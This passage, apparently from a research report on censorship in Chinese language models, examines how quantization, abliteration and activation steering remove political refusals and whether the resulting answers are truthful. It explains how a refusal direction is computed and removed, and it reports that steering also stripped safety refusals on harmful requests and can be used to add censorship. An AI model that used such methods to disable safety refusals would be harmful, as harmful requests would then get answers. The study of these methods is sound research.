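The example works neatly because the weight started exactly on an 8-bit value. If another weight moves by the same amount, from 0.0204 to 0.0207, rounding gives 0.020 before the edit and 0.021 after it, which more than triples the change. If the original weights are spread evenly between the 8-bit values, rounding erases about 70% of such edits and enlarges the other 30%. The average change is then 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003, the same as before rounding. Quantization would therefore make the retraining noisier without cancelling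 it. That noise might be enough to break a brittle edit, which is closer to Marks's original guess than to the idea that quantization simply reverses the retraining.

Rounding could cancel the retraining exactly only if the original weights were already at 8-bit values. This may be why another reply pointed out that DeepSeek trained the full R1 in FP8, an 8-bit format. But Rager and colleagues tested the 70B model, whose weights come from Llama, not the full R1, so R1's training format doesn't straightforwardly explain their result. Even for the full model, the match would be imperfect because FP8 values are unevenly spaced, unlike the usual 8-bit integer values.

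The crawl results don't look like a complete reversal either. The 8-bit R1-1776-70B answered requests about protests and subversive content, which DeepSeek-R1-70B refused, and refused requests about COVID-19, which DeepSeek-R1-70B answered. Its list of sensitive subjects also included a complaint that the central government had long neglected local economies, which is not the official line. Crawl results depend a good deal on chance, so differences in three categories are only a hint.

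Nobody has demonstrated any of these mechanisms in R1-1776. The rounding explanation would be fairly easy to test, since the weights of both 70B models are public and subtracting one set from the other would show how much each weight changed. A reply to Marks's post suggested looking at the size of these changes. If most of them were larger than the gaps between 8-bit values, that would be strong evidence against the rounding explanation.

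Marks's post mentions research in which quantization broke some unlearning methods. Hirundo also calls its method unlearning, so a good score for its full-precision model may not hold for an 8-bit copy.

### How the finding is cited

The crawler study found refusals in an 8-bit quantized copy of the smaller model and described the bf16 version as robust. Casademunt and colleagues cite the study as showing that refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party persist even in "decensored" models, but they don't mention quantization. A reader would naturally conclude that Perplexity's retraining had failed.

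The study's introduction makes this mistake easy to make, because it contrasts Perplexity's clean result on a fixed benchmark with the "substantial body of refusals" that the crawler found, and it also omits the difference in precision. Rager and colleagues do specify that the censored answers came from the quantized model in the abstract they presented at a machine-learning workshop in July 2025.

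## Experiments on removing refusals and what the answers then contain

Perplexity decensored R1 by training it on 40,000 new answers. A cheaper approach is to find and block what happens inside a model when it refuses. This needs no new answers, but the model can draw only on what it has already learned. That includes the Chinese government's official line as well as the facts, so the model may still give false answers once it stops refusing.

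### Finding a direction for refusal

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The activations just before a refusal tend to differ in a consistent way from those just before an ordinary answer. To capture this difference, researchers average the activations over prompts the model refuses, average them again over prompts it answers, and subtract:

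v = (mean of h over refused prompts − mean of h over answered prompts) ÷ length of that difference

Here h is the model's activations at one layer just before it starts to write, and dividing the difference between the averages by its length gives the direction v. Suppose each prompt produced only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for refused prompts and (1, 2) for answered ones. The difference would be (4, 0) and the direction (1, 0), so only the first number would carry information about refusing.

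Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer express this direction. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a multiple of the steering vector v to the activations while the model runs. A negative multiple makes refusals less likely, and a positive one makes them more likely.

The averages reflect any difference between the two groups of prompts. If all the refused prompts were about Chinese politics and all the answered ones were about arithmetic, v would partly represent the topic.

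Arditi and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one direction in a model's activations was enough to disable refusals. Leonard Lin tried this technique on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B in June 2024 and described the results in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*. Refusals on his DECCP questions fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. The model's general ability hardly changed. Its score on MixEval, a blend of public benchmarks, fell from 0.4345 to 0.4285.

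After the edit, the model's English answers tended to match its Chinese ones. The original model had always refused to discuss the Xinjiang detention camps in English, but the edited model answered that the camps were "a complete lie made up by those with ulterior motives". The model refused less often, but this answer is arguably worse for a reader than a refusal.

Lin didn't count how many of the new answers were like this, and *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*, the page for the code, describes the edit as only a proof of concept. But he noticed that Dolphin, a version of Qwen2 that other developers had trained from Alibaba's base model, showed little or no sign of the official line. This suggests that the propaganda came from Alibaba's post-training and that abliteration had removed only part of its effects.

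Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, made the method more precise by weighting each prompt by how strongly the model tends to refuse it. For ordinary chat models, they measured refusal rates before and after steering on general sets of harmful requests. On one set, Qwen2.5-7B's average probability of refusing fell from 91% to 6%. These results show that steering can remove a model's safety refusals, but they provide little evidence about political censorship. In reasoning models trained on R1's answers, they also found a separate direction for thought suppression and could bypass the censorship by steering against it.

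### Multiverse's experiment

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) of Multiverse Computing applied steering specifically to political questions. Phrase matching didn't work to detect refusals in their Qwen models, so they used an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with instructions describing twelve kinds of refusal. These include distorted history and sanitised reframing, so their "refusal rate" also counts state-aligned answers and is closer to a censorship rate.

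The team tested three Qwen3 models before and after steering. The political test used 340 of Promptfoo's China-sensitive prompts, and the safety test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

| Test (all figures in %) | 80B Thinking | 4B Thinking | 4B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| China-sensitive prompts refused | 92.35 → 23.82 | 81.47 → 34.71 | 89.12 → 32.65 |
| Harmful requests refused | 99 → 99 | 98 → 78 | 99 → 55 |
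| MMLU-Pro, engineering | 76.88 → 67.70 | 66.77 → 66.15 | 61.61 → 61.20 |
| MMLU-Pro, philosophy | 72.95 → 69.54 | 55.31 → 57.11 | 58.72 → 59.32 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 75.06 → 75.31 | 67.11 → 67.48 | 67.24 → 66.14 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.66 → 96.13 | 95.00 → 95.07 | 93.40 → 93.63 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 95.73 → 93.90 | 87.20 → 86.59 | 73.78 → 73.17 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 88.54 → 88.54 | 85.77 → 87.99 | 83.92 → 83.36 |

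Most of the ability scores barely changed. The exception is the 80B model's nine-point loss in engineering, which is probably real, because all eight steered versions the team tried scored below the original. Those versions combined four formulas with two sets of training prompts. The version in the table had the fewest political refusals and the largest engineering loss. García-Ferrero and colleagues don't explain why the model got worse at engineering but not at school mathematics.

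Steering weakened safety refusals most in the small models. The 4B Instruct model afterwards refused barely half of the harmful requests. The team suggests that large models represent political and safety refusals more separately than small ones do. This is plausible, but size alone did not protect the 80B model. One of its eight steered versions still refused 99% of the harmful requests, but the others refused only 81% to 92%. The 99% version used a formula that gives less weight to directions in which the answered prompts vary a lot. The team chose it after seeing the test scores, so its refusal rate might be slightly lower on a new set of harmful requests.

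The political result also has two weaknesses. Many of the prompts used to calculate the direction came from another part of the same Promptfoo set, which has many prompts on each topic, so the test mostly shows how steering works on topics already used in the calculation. The same judge sorted the answers for the calculation and scored the steered model. If it misses some kind of propaganda, steering won't target it and the final score won't include it.

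García-Ferrero and colleagues also steered the 80B model to refuse more. They used prompts about politics around the world, such as whether the EU would be better off without Ursula von der Leyen. Refusals of political prompts rose from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on general prompts. Stronger steering raised political refusals to 72% with a modest effect on general prompts, but when the team aimed for 100%, the model refused most general prompts too. So the steering direction isn't specific to China, and a developer could use the same method to add censorship.

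They also argue that refusal is not a single direction, because their vector is spread over many activation values, with the ten largest making up only 1.9% of its total magnitude. This doesn't follow, because a single direction in a model can involve thousands of values, just as north-east has both a northern and an eastern component.

### Why the target was not zero

García-Ferrero and colleagues consider a refusal rate of 30% to 40% on the political prompts a reasonable target, because some of the prompts could count as harmful for inciting insurrection or involving acts with severe legal consequences. One example in the judge's instructions asks for "a propaganda assault" blaming the Communist Party's campaigns of 1964 for later famines and purges. A model might decline to write that for reasons unrelated to Chinese censorship. The 80B model's refusal rate of 23.82% is below the target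 range, so the team considers its political refusals fully removed.

That makes the figure very hard to compare with other residual rates. Interpretic's 3.5% is far lower, but Interpretic used Pan and Xu's questions, which neutrally ask for information and give a model little legitimate reason to refuse. Multiverse's team didn't report how many of the 81 prompts its model still refused were requests for incitement and how many were ordinary questions, such as ones about Tiananmen Square.

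The target itself is a rough estimate. A cautious American model can be far above it, as Naseh and colleagues found with o3-mini-high.

It also casts doubt on the claim that steering preserved safety. If 30% of the 340 prompts deserve a refusal, as the team's own standard implies, the steered 80B model should have refused 102. It refused only 81, so it must have answered at least 21 that it should have declined. The JailbreakBench score wouldn't show this, because its 100 requests cover general harms such as fraud. Labelling each Promptfoo prompt as harmful or merely political before the test, and reporting a separate refusal rate for each group, would solve both problems.

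### Answers that are no longer refusals but still false

García-Ferrero and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the steered models' answers were correct. Casademunt and colleagues tested correctness on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They compared several ways of getting truthful answers from a censored model, including using abliterated versions that community developers had already published.

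The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics, such as Tibet, Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 for false to 100 for correct, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, used ten of them to tune their methods, and tested on the other 90.

A question that the model always refuses averages 50 under this scheme, so it is unlikely to be among the lowest-scoring. The selection favours questions that draw falsehoods, which puts abliteration at a disadvantage because it targets refusals, and Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4% of the time to begin with. The researchers expect abliteration to largely remove the censorship on questions that the model always refuses. Lin's experiment gives reason to doubt this, because he kept only refused questions and abliteration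 still turned some of the refusals into propaganda, though in an older and smaller model.

To measure how truthful the answers were, Casademunt and colleagues collected more than 1,500 reference facts from repeated answers by GPT-4.1 mini and had a Google model check them. A judge then compared each answer with these facts. The standard for truth therefore comes from American models, but many of the facts are concrete, such as that police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008 over his role in Charter 08.

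| Measure (all figures in %) | Qwen3-32B, original → abliterated | Qwen3-VL-8B, original → abliterated | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6.4 → 0.8 | 17.6 → 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Facts mentioned per answer | 44.9 → 61.2 | 14.1 → 24.5 | 82.0 |
| Answers with at least one falsehood | 36.6 → 23.4 | 45.4 → 57.8 | 3.9 |
| Facts recovered over ten answers | 68.8 → 85.7 | 26.5 → 42.5 | 97.8 |
| Facts contradicted over ten answers | 22.2 → 9.0 | 43.8 → 38.0 | 0.8 |

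The last two rows pool ten answers to each question. A fact counts as recovered if the answers state it correctly more often than they contradict it.

Abliteration almost eliminated refusals in both models, but it raised the share of responses containing a falsehood in the 8B model and lowered it in the other. Most of the rise can be explained by the 8B model answering more often, since a refusal makes no claims and so can't contain a falsehood. The original 8B model gave a real answer 82.4% of the time, and 45.4% of all its responses contained a falsehood, or about 55% of its real answers. If abliteration had only turned refusals into answers of the same quality, the overall figure would have risen to about 55%, close to the observed 57.8%. The abliterated 8B model mentioned more facts, but its answers were no less likely to include a falsehood.

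The same calculation for Qwen3-32B gives a fall from 39% of real answers to 24%, so there the answers themselves became more truthful. Removing the refusal direction may not deserve all the credit. The community developers followed it with some light training to repair any damage, and Casademunt and colleagues found that training on Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset, could make these models more truthful by itself. (When DeepSeek's model had written the Alpaca answers, the benefit mostly disappeared.)

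When asked what restrictions on Tibetan Buddhist practice human rights groups had reported, the abliterated 8B model listed several in one response, including limits on the number of monks, and contradicted none of the reference facts. In another response, it wrote that "Tibet is a region of China where people live a happy life" and contradicted eight of the facts. The judge correctly marked both responses as non-refusals.

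Other methods show even more clearly that reducing refusals does not necessarily make answers more truthful. In one, researchers had Qwen3-32B continue the user's side of the conversation instead of its own. This eliminated refusals but gave the least truthful answers of the methods compared, lowering the average honesty score from 42.8 to 37.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Showing the model 16 earlier exchanges with truthful answers left refusals at 4.6% and raised the honesty score to 66.1, compared with 55.2 for abliteration.

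No method removed all the false answers. At best, 16.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers still contained a falsehood, about four times the rate for GPT-4.1 mini.

Some of the omissions could be due to gaps in the models' knowledge, especially in the smaller model, but training for general honesty recovered many of the missing facts. Casademunt and colleagues trained the models on conversations, unrelated to censored topics, in which a user asks whether the previous reply was honest and the assistant assesses it truthfully. Over ten answers, this raised the share of facts recovered from the 8B model from 26.5% to 73.2%, compared with 42.5% for abliteration. The model evidently already contained these facts, and removing refusals left many of them hidden. Qwen3-32B gained much less from honesty training, reaching 77.3%, and abliteration worked better for that model.

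The original Qwen3-32B could also identify many of its own falsehoods. When the researchers presented its answers as another model's, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and only 8% of the truthful ones.

DeepSeek's R1 also contains the facts. Casademunt and colleagues gave a May 2025 update of R1 truthful example conversations and, in a separate test, had it continue a transcript in which an "unbiased AI" speaks. With either method, the share of facts recovered over ten answers rose from 26% to roughly 90%, without any change to the weights. This fits Naseh and colleagues' finding that the original R1, once they had worked around its censorship, often gave more accurate answers than R1-1776. Perplexity may have spent much of its effort training R1 to give answers it could already give.
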